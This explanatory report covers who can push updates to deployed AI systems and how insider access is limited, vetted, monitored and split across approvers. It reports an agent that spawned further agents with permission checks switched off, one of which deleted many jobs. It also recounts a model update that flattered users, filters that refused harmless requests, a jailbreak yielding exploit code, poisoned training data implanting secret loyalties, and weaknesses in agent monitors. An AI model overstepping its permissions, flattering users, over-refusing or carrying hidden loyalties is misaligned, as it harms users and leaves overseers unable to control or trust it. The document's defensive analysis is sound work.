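# Who controls updates to widely used AI systems, and how the people who can push them are trusted and checked

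## What an update to a deployed AI system is and how it reaches users

A deployed AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a trained AI model together with the software through which people use it. Developers keep changing these systems after release, often under the same product name. An update is any change to the model or the software that can alter what the system does for users. A security patch is an update meant to fix an ordinary software flaw or a gap in the system's safeguards.

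Much of this resembles ordinary software maintenance, but a popular AI service usually runs on servers rather than on its users' machines, so a change can reach millions of people without their installing anything. Programmers also don't write a model's behaviour line by line. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that a model learns its behaviour from training data, so someone who poisons that data can change the model without leaving the kind of altered code that security tools flag.

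### The parts that can change

The core of a deployed AI system is its model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. The developer places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language, before every conversation. Safety filters, which are separate programs or models, block or flag harmful requests and answers (Anthropic calls its filters "classifiers"). Serving software loads the weights onto machines and runs them, and routing determines which version of the model answers a given request. Many systems can also call tools, such as a search engine or a company database. The last part is the app on the user's device.

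| Part | How fast a change takes effect | Who typically makes it | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Days to months of training, then minutes to hours to swap in the new file | Training researchers, then the engineers who run the servers | Training records and a new stored version; users may see nothing if the product name stays the same |
| System prompt | Minutes, from the next conversation | Product or model-behaviour staff, sometimes one person | An edit history, if the developer keeps one; usually nothing that users can see |
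| Safety filter | Minutes for a threshold, days or weeks for retraining | Safeguards staff | A settings record or new filter version; users notice more or fewer refusals |
| Serving software | Minutes to hours | Infrastructure engineers | Code history and deployment logs |
| Routing | Seconds to minutes | Engineers on duty | A settings record, and sometimes a notice to the user |
| Connected tools | At once, whenever the tool's owner changes it | The owner, often another company | The owner's records and the system's log of calls to the tool |
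| App on the device | Hours to weeks, as users install it | App developers | A version number that the user can look up |

The times are rough, and a careful developer deliberately slows several of them down.

The last column also assumes that the change was made by the normal route. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker with administrator rights on a serving machine who alters the system prompt in memory. The stored copy doesn't change, so its edit history has no record of the alteration. Any evidence would be in low-level records of which program accessed another program's memory. For new weights, the paper recommends recording who submitted the version, whether its cryptographic signature is valid, and whether the training job followed an approved configuration.

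When several parts change at once, even the developer can have trouble working out what happened. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which touched the weights:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default for how much the model reasons before answering, a setting that the app sends along with each request.
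- On March 26 it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning, once, from sessions that had sat idle for over an hour. Because of a bug the clearing recurred on every later turn, and the assistant lost its record of why it was doing what it was doing.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words".

Programmers who sent requests straight to the same models through the API, the interface for other companies' software, escaped all three. Each change hit a different slice of users on its own schedule, so the whole thing looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce it. The company reversed the reasoning default after 34 days and the prompt line after four, and it fixed the bug after 15. (The prompt line disappeared with a numbered release of the app, which blurs the rows of the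 table a little.)

### One weakness, four possible repairs

When someone finds a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards, the developer can edit the system prompt, adjust a safety filter, retrain the model, or reroute traffic to a different model. The case of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, illustrates these options fairly well.

Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work, which several weaker models could reproduce, but the company still closed the gap.

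The quickest repair would have been an extra sentence in the system prompt, which one person can write in minutes. But the sentence would then be included in every conversation, even though the great majority have nothing to do with the weakness, and a user who has talked the model out of one instruction can try to talk it out of another. An added instruction can also have side effects that testing misses. The word-limit line in Claude Code passed weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests, run after the complaints, showed a 3% drop on one measure. Because one person can edit the system prompt so quickly, it is also an obvious target for misuse. xAI has blamed unauthorised edits to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok for some of the chatbot's odder behaviour.

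Anthropic chose to train a new filter on the behaviour described in the Amazon report, and this filter blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The work took less than three weeks and involved Amazon and several parts of the US government, whose testers tried both the old and new safeguards. The new filter is worse for ordinary programmers because it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

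Developers can quickly loosen a filter that catches too much. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" set off Fable 5's safeguards the day after launch and got a normal answer soon afterwards. A more careful revision takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes several weeks of work, in which staff rewrote the rules for what the biology filter should catch, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data, retrained the filter, and checked that it still caught the dangerous material. In the company's tests, the updated system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

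Retraining the model is the deepest fix, because the change is in the weights and applies wherever they run. It is also the slowest option and involves the most people: training researchers, evaluators, safety reviewers and the engineers who deploy the result. Training that removes one behaviour can alter others, so much of the testing has to be repeated. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

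Rerouting takes a few people and almost no time, but it gives users a less capable model. When a filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time. The filter and the router work together here, and real repairs usually combine several of the four types. The bluntest form of rerouting is to cut off everyone's access to the model. Anthropic did this on June 12, when a US order barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 with immediate effect and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Service returned on July 1.

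Developers also choose whether users can see a change. At launch, Anthropic planned to silently weaken Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier language models. After an outcry, the company dropped the secrecy the following evening. The software developer Simon Willison reported that, under the new arrangement, flagged requests visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API returns a reason for each refusal.

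### Authority, access and knowledge

"Who can change the system?" can be a question about approval authority, push access or knowledge. Approval authority is the recognised right to decide that a change may go live. Push access is the technical ability to put a change into the live system, with or without permission. Knowledge is what a person needs to use either the authority or the access well, or to abuse it.

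A person may have the authority to order a change, the ability to make it, or knowledge of the system's weak points without having the others. A chief executive may have the authority but not know how to make the change, while an engineer on night duty may be able to make it in a minute but have no right to decide on it. A researcher who left last month has neither the authority nor the ability, but still knows where the weak points are.

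People can change a live model without having permission to deploy updates. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a pipeline that automatically retrains a model and deploys the result with no human review of what changed. Anyone who can slip examples into that pipeline's data can change the live model, but they would not appear on a list of authorised deployers.

Knowledge gets less attention than it should. Banerjee and Aarne note that an attacker inside the company can study the programs that screen training data and craft poisoned examples to get past them, while an outsider can only guess how those programs work. The people who approve updates need knowledge too. The faulty Claude Code change of March 26 passed multiple human and automated reviews. Anthropic later repeated the review with its own models, and Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 still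 missed it. A reviewer who has full authority but too little context or skill will approve changes they would otherwise have refused.

A company can withdraw someone's authority with a memo and their access by closing an account. To deal with what they know, it has to change the system so that the old knowledge is no longer useful, because knowledge can't be withdrawn.

### Three forms of delivery

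Where a model runs determines which users its developer can push changes to. If the developer hosts the model, it can reach every user. It can patch the model, reroute it or switch it off within the day, as Anthropic did on June 12.

Many customers use a copy of an AI system that a cloud company runs. In Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon's staff own and operate and the developer cannot access. An update therefore has to reach each cloud separately. When Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on July 1, Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds as quickly as it could. Customers who use these copies have to trust the cloud company's staff, rather than the developer's, with the access needed to push updates.

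According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the US Department of War (the Pentagon) uses Claude Gov, a set of models with different safeguards from the public ones, through Anthropic's partner platforms. In a 2026 lawsuit, the government argued that Anthropic might cut off the military's Claude, or push a harmful update, in the middle of an operation. *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, who replied that Anthropic's staff cannot log into the department's systems and that any update needs the approval of both the government and its cloud provider. The company also told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for models that the Pentagon has deployed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

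Anthropic had every reason to say so, but the government also conceded that it had no evidence Anthropic could update the Pentagon's copy without consent (S&P Global, *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*). An audit was under way at the time. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) wrote that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access once its technology is in a national security system.

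So the customer and its cloud company could refuse any new version, but Anthropic kept the knowledge of how to build one. The developer still has a great deal of influence before delivery. In September a federal appeals court, ruling under a different statute, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product by training restrictions into it. That reasoning does not depend on Anthropic having remote access.

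Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and they cannot push updates to those copies. They can release a better version, but they cannot make anyone install it or recall the old one. Whoever runs the file can also leave out the system prompt and the safety filters, since these sit outside the weights. Government orders aimed at hosted services can also miss these models. Techzine's *'Fix this code'* notes that open-weight models fell outside the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5. In a short forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Adam Mcmurchie (2026) worries that safeguards that work today will be easy to beat in a few years, when later improvements cannot reach the copies already in circulation. That seems right for downloadable weights, though a developer can patch or retire a model that it hosts. One advantage of downloaded weights is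 that nobody can push a bad update to them, and they stay the same until their holder replaces them.

### Security terms, and the trouble with few hands

A system has integrity if nobody has changed it secretly or without authorisation. Banerjee and Aarne group integrity with confidentiality (protecting secrets) and availability (keeping the service running), and argue that government and industry both give it too little attention. Integrity is narrower than quality or safety. All three Claude Code changes made the product worse, but none breached its integrity, because the company made them knowingly through its normal process.

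A signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved an exact file. If someone changes even one of the billions of numbers in a model's weights, the signature no longer matches. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing saved versions of a model to defend against an attacker who trains a poisoned copy and replaces the real one with it. A signature does not show that the file is safe or that the key holder is honest.

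Rollback means returning the live system to an earlier version. It requires a working copy of that version, and it does not undo what the bad version has already done. Someone also has to decide to roll back, which can take time. Anthropic kept its lower reasoning default for weeks after users began to complain, and tried several redesigns of the settings display before reversing the change.

An insider is a person, such as an employee, contractor or executive, who can misuse access that they hold legitimately. The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job needs. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a set of recommendations from the American research institute RAND, applies this rule to model weights by limiting access by role. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* extends it to software, with a separate credential and minimal privileges for each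 application that uses the model.

The principle of least privilege favours giving push access to few people, because each additional person is someone else an attacker could bribe or hack. Suppose that each person with access can push a change alone and has a 1% chance per year, independently, of taking a bribe or having a password stolen. (The 1% is invented for illustration.) The chance that an attacker gets at least one of n people in a year is then 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ, which is about 63% for a hundred people and 5% for five.

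But the formula is based only on the number of people, not on what each of them can do. On a list of five, each person holds a larger share of the control, and fewer colleagues are close enough to the work to notice something odd. The five may well be senior, too. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal reviews that might catch them. Such a person might want to plant a secret loyalty, which is behaviour that makes a model covertly serve a particular person or group. Junior engineers are also a risk, because they handle training data and weights directly and attract less notice.

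Shortening the list of people who can push updates helps most against an outsider looking for one weak person, and does little against a dishonest insider who is already on it. Requiring a second person for every change helps in both cases, because the outsider must compromise two people and the insider must find an accomplice. But if only five people are on the list, it may be hard to find a second one when an urgent patch is needed at three in the morning.

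## Choosing, restricting and removing the people who can push changes

A developer that wants a short list of trustworthy people with push access needs to list every person and automated account that can push a change, remove the access that nobody needs, and vet the people who remain. It then needs to grant access for a limited time and a stated reason, monitor how people use it, and withdraw it when someone changes role or leaves. The order matters mostly because vetting is expensive and error-prone, and shortening the list first leaves fewer people to vet.

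Little of this is specific to AI. Governments and nuclear plant operators have worried about insiders for decades, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes an Insider Threat Mitigation Guide that any organisation can use. In September 2026 CISA revised the guide for the first time since 2020. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), the new material covers AI, remote work, access control, visitor screening and involuntary departures. Insider threats here include carelessness and honest mistakes as well as malice. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) gives an example from CISA itself, whose acting director had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception.

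### Listing everyone who can push a change

For each part of the system, from the weights to the connected tools, the list should name the people who can change it directly and those who can change it indirectly, because unexpected access is usually indirect. A deployment program that copies approved versions onto the servers has push access. So does anyone who can edit that program's instructions or read its password, and any administrator who can add people to the group that runs it.

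Asking team leaders who has access takes an afternoon and produces the official answer. Exporting the permissions from every system takes days or weeks and finds forgotten accounts, but it can miss routes that cross from one system to another. The most convincing method is to have a trusted tester try to push a harmless change from accounts that shouldn't be able to, though this takes skilled people's time and puts the live service at some risk.

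Any such list starts to go out of date when someone writes a new script. FedScoop's *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security vendor Illumio, recommends mapping access continuously instead of once. Illumio has a commercial interest in that advice, but the piece also cites a US defence counterintelligence bulletin in which 44% of the organisations surveyed had little or no view of what their AI agents were doing.

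The counts are useful to outsiders too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers tell regulators, in confidence, roughly how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, how many can fine-tune it (train it further), and how many can access the weights. For someone worried about altered models, the first counts to check are probably how many people can fine-tune the model and how many can put a new version into service, though the paper doesn't single out the latter.

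If a company learns about an access route from an outsider, its list of routes was incomplete. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software use a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The key let the contractors use models but not change them, and nobody took any weights.

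A security blogger's review of the company's latest risk disclosures, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), puts the same vendors' human-feedback workforce at roughly 50,000 people, whom only the vendors had vetted. None of them needs push access to do the job, but where their feedback goes into training, each has a small influence on future weights. They therefore belong on a separate list of people who can affect a model without deploying it.

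### Removing access that nobody needs

A company can delete any access that nobody has used for, say, 90 days. This is easy, but it may remove access that someone needs in a rare emergency. It can also review the list with each manager, which is slower and tends to remove little, because managers rarely offer to cut their own team's access. Or it can remove all standing access and restore it on request. The company then quickly learns who needs what, but this disrupts some work and angers some engineers.

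*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. This was part of a larger programme that also included blocking outbound traffic by default and retiring old infrastructure. For the programme, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, some researchers left model training for a while, and product teams paused most new features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their normal work, and most had done so by early summer. The company didn't say how many accounts had access before and after, so outsiders can't tell how large the reduction was.

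In a November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by The Indian Express, five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository was so messy that those details may once have been hard to find, but AI agents can now search through it. OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared one contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It added that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One source said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

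The two accounts can both be true, since several of the complaints are about the past and the reply is mostly about the present. Neither is about push access, and an engineer who can read a program can't necessarily change the running copy. Read access can still help a saboteur get poisoned data past the screening programs, and the more people have it, the more accounts an intruder can use to get in. In July, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI, with help from an Anthropic model, broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached internal systems, including the shared repository.

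If the list of people who can push changes shrinks and then quietly grows back, the removal hasn't worked. A less obvious sign of failure is that engineers start asking a colleague to push changes for them. This means the list is too short for the work, and the log names the wrong person for those changes.

### Vetting the people who remain

Vetting can include interviews, checks of criminal records, past employment, finances and foreign ties, and further reviews every year or so. Any of these can miss a malicious employee or flag an honest one, and because malicious employees are rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber the correct ones.

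Suppose that a company has 3,000 staff, of whom 3 are malicious, and that its check flags 80% of malicious people and 2% of everyone else. (The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for an AI company.) On average the check then produces:

- 3 × 0.80 = 2.4 true alarms
- 2,997 × 0.02 ≈ 60 false alarms

So about 2 of the 62 people flagged are malicious, or 4%. A company that dismissed all 62 would lose about 60 innocent people and still have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of keeping at least one of the three malicious employees.

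One remedy is to check the flagged people a second time. If the second check has the same error rates and is independent of the first, it leaves on average about 1.9 malicious people and 1.2 innocent ones, which is a far more useful list. But a malicious person now has to fail both checks to be caught, so the chance that at least one of the three gets through rises to 74%. Real checks also aren't independent, since someone with family and a bank account abroad may well look suspicious both times.

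It is better to reduce the number of people with push access first, and then check only those who still have it. If 50 people have access, the company should expect about one false alarm, which it can investigate properly and politely. The 50 may not be typical of the 3,000, though, since a spy would try to get one of those jobs.

A check at hiring also misses people who turn against their employer later. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. When agents arrested Ding in 2024, the Justice Department alleged that he had stolen over 500 files and secretly worked for two Chinese companies. Google had hired him in 2019 and, according to the indictment, he began copying files in 2022, so even a perfect check at hiring might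 have found nothing.

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing described by The Indian Express, the engineer had used an employee AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was recruiting for a new AI venture. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and the case has not reached a verdict. OpenAI said it saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers said AI companies need tighter limits on what employees can access.

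The Google conviction, the recorder charge and the Reuters account of OpenAI's code all concern secrets. None involves an altered model, so they can't tell us how often anyone tries to alter one. They do show that outside interests make an effort to recruit people inside these companies, and the Google case shows that one such person kept a trusted job while working for somebody else. A person who will copy a file for a foreign company might also change one, but changing a live model requires different access and carries a different risk of discovery.

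People who guard nuclear material have reached similar conclusions about vetting. Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) lists the belief that background checks will solve the problem as a common mistake. In August 2014, someone drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of Belgium's Doel 4 reactor. The damage kept the reactor shut for months, and investigators suspected an insider but never publicly identified one. The US Department of Energy repeats its vetting every year, with medical, psychological and security reviews for people in its most sensitive nuclear jobs. Delaney and colleagues concede that even the best personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch.

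### What vetting costs

The 60 false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across the staff. Suppose that 600 of the 3,000 staff come from countries that the check treats as suspicious, and that it wrongly flags 8% of them and 0.5% of the other 2,400, which gives 48 and 12 false alarms. The overall error rate is still 2%, but four fifths of the people wrongly flagged come from one fifth of the workforce. This is unfair to a lot of people, because the industry hires so many of its researchers from abroad. It's also poor security, because a company that focuses on one nationality will miss a resentful citizen. A company can reduce the problem by flagging people for their conduct, such as copying files unrelated to their jobs, rather than for where they come from.

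Restrictions also make a company less open. AI research grew out of universities, and the leading companies have kept some of that culture because it attracts staff and helps ideas spread. Openness also helps with safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, requires the company to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Previously, it had to share them with all regular-clearance staff. Anthropic says it made the change to keep sensitive information in fewer hands, which is sensible. But the policy also relies on those readers to object if the public version leaves out something important, and there may now be fewer of them.

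Vetting also has to be fast. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. If vetting delays every hire by two months, managers start looking for ways around it, such as bringing people in as contractors under a lighter check. When that happens, the vetting has failed, however low its error rates. Another bad sign is a backlog of flags that nobody ever resolves.

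### Granting access for a limited time

Someone with standing access can push a change at any hour of the year. The alternative is for people to request access, give a reason, and lose it after a set period. If twenty engineers each need push access for about three hours a week, standing access creates 20 × 8,760 = 175,200 person-hours a year in which a thief could push a change with a stolen login. Access on request reduces that to 20 × 3 × 52 = 3,120, less than 2% as many.

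That helps a lot against outsiders but much less against insiders, who can wait for a legitimate reason or make one up. Even then, an investigator can later compare the written reason with what the person did.

Anthropic has a related rule that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, according to its February 2026 risk report. This limits how long a stolen session is useful, but an employee who still has permission can log in again.

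The system can grant requests automatically when they match an open work ticket, or send them to a manager or colleague for approval. Automatic grants take almost no effort, but they stop only people who won't open a ticket. Human approval takes minutes at best and much longer at night, so the company needs a separate arrangement for emergencies. The check has failed if approvers accept reasons like "maintenance" within seconds, or if grants renew automatically.

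### Watching how people use their access

Logs should record who pushed what, when, and for what stated reason. A company can then review a sample afterwards, raise alerts in real time, or have an AI model read everything and pass unusual cases to people. Anthropic plans the last of these in its policy, which describes using AI to search central logs of all critical AI-development work for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders.

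Employees' agents now do much of what employees used to do by hand, often with the same permissions, so monitoring employees includes monitoring their agents. According to the review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's automated monitors read all the traffic in one category of agent use, but only a quarter of the high-impact actions by common coding agents and 0.2% or less of some other internal traffic. About 50 cases a week reach a human reviewer. A staff member from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. At the end of August, the company said it had extended the monitoring to most other internal uses of its strongest models as agents.

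The review also describes an incident in which monitoring failed. An employee whose AI use Anthropic was not logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. The company found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

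Someone also has to check that the logging works. For eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback vendors ran without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. An alert for logs that suddenly stop takes little work to set up, as does a rule that the people being monitored can't change the settings.

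Monitoring staff takes away some of their privacy, uses reviewers' time and reduces trust in the company. CISA's January 2026 guidance, which Inside Privacy summarises, recommends a team that combines cybersecurity, physical security and personnel knowledge. For example, a security engineer can see that someone downloaded the deployment code at midnight, but may need a colleague in personnel to explain that this person has just moved to the deployment team.

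### Withdrawing access when someone moves or leaves

It is easier to overlook someone's permissions when they change roles than when they leave. The person keeps the old permissions in case they're useful, collects new ones, and after three moves can do more than anyone intended. The simple fix is to remove all permissions at each move and have the new manager request what the new job needs, though this slows the person's first week.

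When someone leaves, the main choice is when to cut their access. If they resign on good terms, the company can let them keep limited access while they hand over their work, though they seldom need push access for that. If the company dismisses them, it should cut their access before telling them, even though this feels insulting and is unnecessary for most people. In December 2025 US prosecutors alleged that two brothers deleted about 96 databases of government information, starting within minutes after a federal contractor fired them. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the revised CISA guide includes new guidance on such "adverse employee separations".

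When someone leaves, the company has to close their account, replace any shared passwords they may know and keys they may have copied, and either stop the agents and scheduled programs that still run under their name or give them new owners. It can check this by trying the old credentials of five people who left last quarter. The process has failed if any of those credentials still works, or if the log contains a change made under someone's name after they left.

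### Stealing weights and altering them

Most published security measures for AI models address theft, and some of them do nothing to prevent alteration. Most of the controls in the table are ones Anthropic lists for protecting its weights. The judgements about how well they protect against alteration are inferences from how each control works.

| Measure | Against copying the weights out | Against altering the live system |
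|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Strong, because the files run to terabytes and copying them takes a long time | None, because nothing has to leave |
| Blocking storage outside the company | Strong | None |
| Approved devices, hardware keys and network locations | Good against outsiders with stolen logins | The same, but a real employee passes all of them |
| Fewer people who can read the weights | Strong | Partial, because a person can edit a system prompt or filter without reading the weights |
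| Fewer people who can write to the live system | Weak | Strong |
| Central monitoring | Looks for large transfers | Has to look for small, ordinary-seeming changes |

A company that is well defended against theft of its model's weights may still be open to a harmful edit. Stealing the weights requires moving a very large file past the company's defences, while altering the system may take only one sentence in the system prompt, which can look like normal work. Requiring a second person's approval helps with both, as long as the rule covers changes as well as access to the weights.

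RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* also focused originally on theft. It defines five security levels by the attacker each would probably stop. Level 3 covers criminal gangs and insiders, level 4 covers routine operations by hackers from the most capable states, and level 5 covers those states' highest-priority operations. The report's main recommendations include an insider threat programme and a cut in the number of people authorised to access the weights. An insider backed by a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop than the insiders level 3 covers. Anthropic uses level 4 as a rough guide to what the industry will need once models can replace scarce weapons specialists, and it extends the idea from stolen models to modified ones.

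### Which insiders developers plan for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 (version 2.2) divided insiders into two groups solely by their access to the systems that process model weights. Basic insiders have no access, while sophisticated insiders have standing access or can request it for a limited time. Under ASL-3, the security level it then required for its strongest models, Anthropic committed to guarding against basic insiders but put sophisticated insiders out of scope. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

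The company explained its reasons in the policy's change log. For biological and chemical weapons, it expected misuse to come through a widely shared jailbreak rather than stolen weights, and it thought the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. For automated AI research, it was worried about sabotage by AI systems, which doesn't depend on theft. These are reasonable arguments about theft, but they don't apply to secret changes in a live model, because a single employee making such changes can affect every user.

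Version 3.4 no longer sets requirements in terms of basic and sophisticated insiders. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections, but according to its February 2026 risk report, those still don't cover sophisticated insiders. The August report also leaves them out, and in it Anthropic says that no leading developer can currently defend against them. Almost anyone who can put new weights onto the servers is a sophisticated insider by this definition. A person who can only edit the system prompt may count as a basic one. It's also unclear whether the definition covers a cloud company's staff, who may be able to reach the machines that hold the weights.

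OpenAI has been less specific. Its spokesperson, Elana Widmann, told Reuters that the company invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, but did not say which insiders it expects to stop.

Anthropic's current policy recommends that the whole AI industry adopt controls against malicious staff with the highest level of access, and it mentions unauthorised changes to models as well as theft. The controls would have to be strong enough to bind everyone up to the chief executive. These recommendations would apply once AI can automate research, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

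## Requiring more than one person for each change

A company can vet and shorten its list of people with push access, but each person left on the list can still push a harmful change alone. Two-person approval prevents this with a technical rule that no change goes live until someone other than its author has approved it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) compares it to a vault that opens only with two people's keys, and points to similar rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. Code review is a weaker version, which in many teams is only a custom that an engineer in a hurry can skip.

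### From proposal to release

1. An engineer submits the exact new text, setting or file, with a reason for the change. The system computes its hash, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone alters the file.
2. A colleague who understands that part of the system reviews the change. The author shouldn't always choose the reviewer, because a dishonest author will choose whoever reads least.
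3. Software blocks the change until the reviewer approves it. The approval covers only the version with that hash, so an author who then alters a single word needs a new one.
4. An automated account copies the approved version to the live servers. No employee knows that account's password, so nobody can do this by hand.
5. The system records who proposed the change, who approved it and which tests it passed, in a log that neither person can edit.

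Without the block and the automated account, the company has only a policy, which anyone with push access can ignore. Banerjee and Aarne want a similar procedure before a new model is deployed, with a log that also states how the model should behave. They also want an independent check that the running model is the one people approved.

The reviewer checks different things depending on which part of the system changes. A colleague can read an edit to the system prompt in a minute. A new threshold for a safety filter is a single number, which means little without test results. Nobody can read new weights, so the reviewer is approving the training records and the evaluations instead. Someone other than the person who made the change should run those evaluations, because otherwise the reviewer is relying on the person they're supposed to be checking.

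### Any m of n

Two-person approval is the simplest useful case of an m-of-n rule, under which any m of n keyholders must agree. Suppose again that each person has an independent 1% chance per year of being compromised. With p for that chance, the probability that at least m of the n are compromised is

P = Σ (from k = m to n) C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. For 20 people and a rule of two, this is 1 minus the chance that nobody is compromised (81.8%) and minus the chance that exactly one person is (16.5%), which leaves 1.7%.

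The same formula gives the chance of finding enough people for an urgent change. The last column assumes each person is reachable at night half the time.

| People (n) | Must agree (m) | Enough are compromised | Enough are reachable at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 18% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 | 4.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1% | 81% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.001% | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 0.003% | 77% |

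For a team of five, requiring a second person for each change cuts the risk about fiftyfold, but on roughly one night in five the team can't make an urgent change. Requiring a third person reduces an already small risk and leaves the team unable to make urgent changes half the time. A team of twenty that requires two people can nearly always act, but its risk is about 17 times that of a team of five with the same rule.

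A company can often do better by making its approvers easier to reach than by changing the approval rule. If it pays five people to be on call and each is reachable 90% of the time, at least two are available on more than 99.9% of nights and at least three on about 99%. For the remaining nights, it needs emergency access that bypasses the rule and is recorded.

Software usually enforces an m-of-n rule by counting approvals, and whoever administers the software can change the count. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir described in 1979, enforces it with mathematics. Take a secret number, say 7, and a line that crosses the vertical axis at that height, such as y = 7 + 3x. One keyholder gets the point (1, 10), another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the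 axis at any height. For a rule of five, the line becomes a curve of degree four, which takes five points to fix. (Real systems use a kind of arithmetic in which too few points give no hint of the secret.)

Once a key, such as one for signing files, has been split by secret sharing, no administrator can lower the number of shares needed to recover it. But secret sharing protects the key and can't ensure that the keyholders read what they sign. Losing shares is also serious, because under a five-of-seven rule nobody can recover the key once three are gone.

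### When approvers aren't independent

The percentages in the table are accurate only if each engineer's chance of being compromised is independent of the others'. Suppose the five engineers use one login system, whose administrator can reset any of their passwords. If the administrator also has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that somebody can defeat the two-person rule is 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.00098), or about 1.1%. This is eleven times the figure in the table, and nearly all of it comes from the administrator. Requiring three engineers instead of two would only lower it to about 1.0%.

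A shared device has a similar effect. If two engineers approve changes from the same machine, or their laptops install software from the same management server, one piece of malware may be able to propose a change and approve it. Two engineers with the same boss may be quite independent when a stranger offers a bribe and not at all independent when the boss tells them both to hurry up. (An owner who orders a change is the extreme case.)

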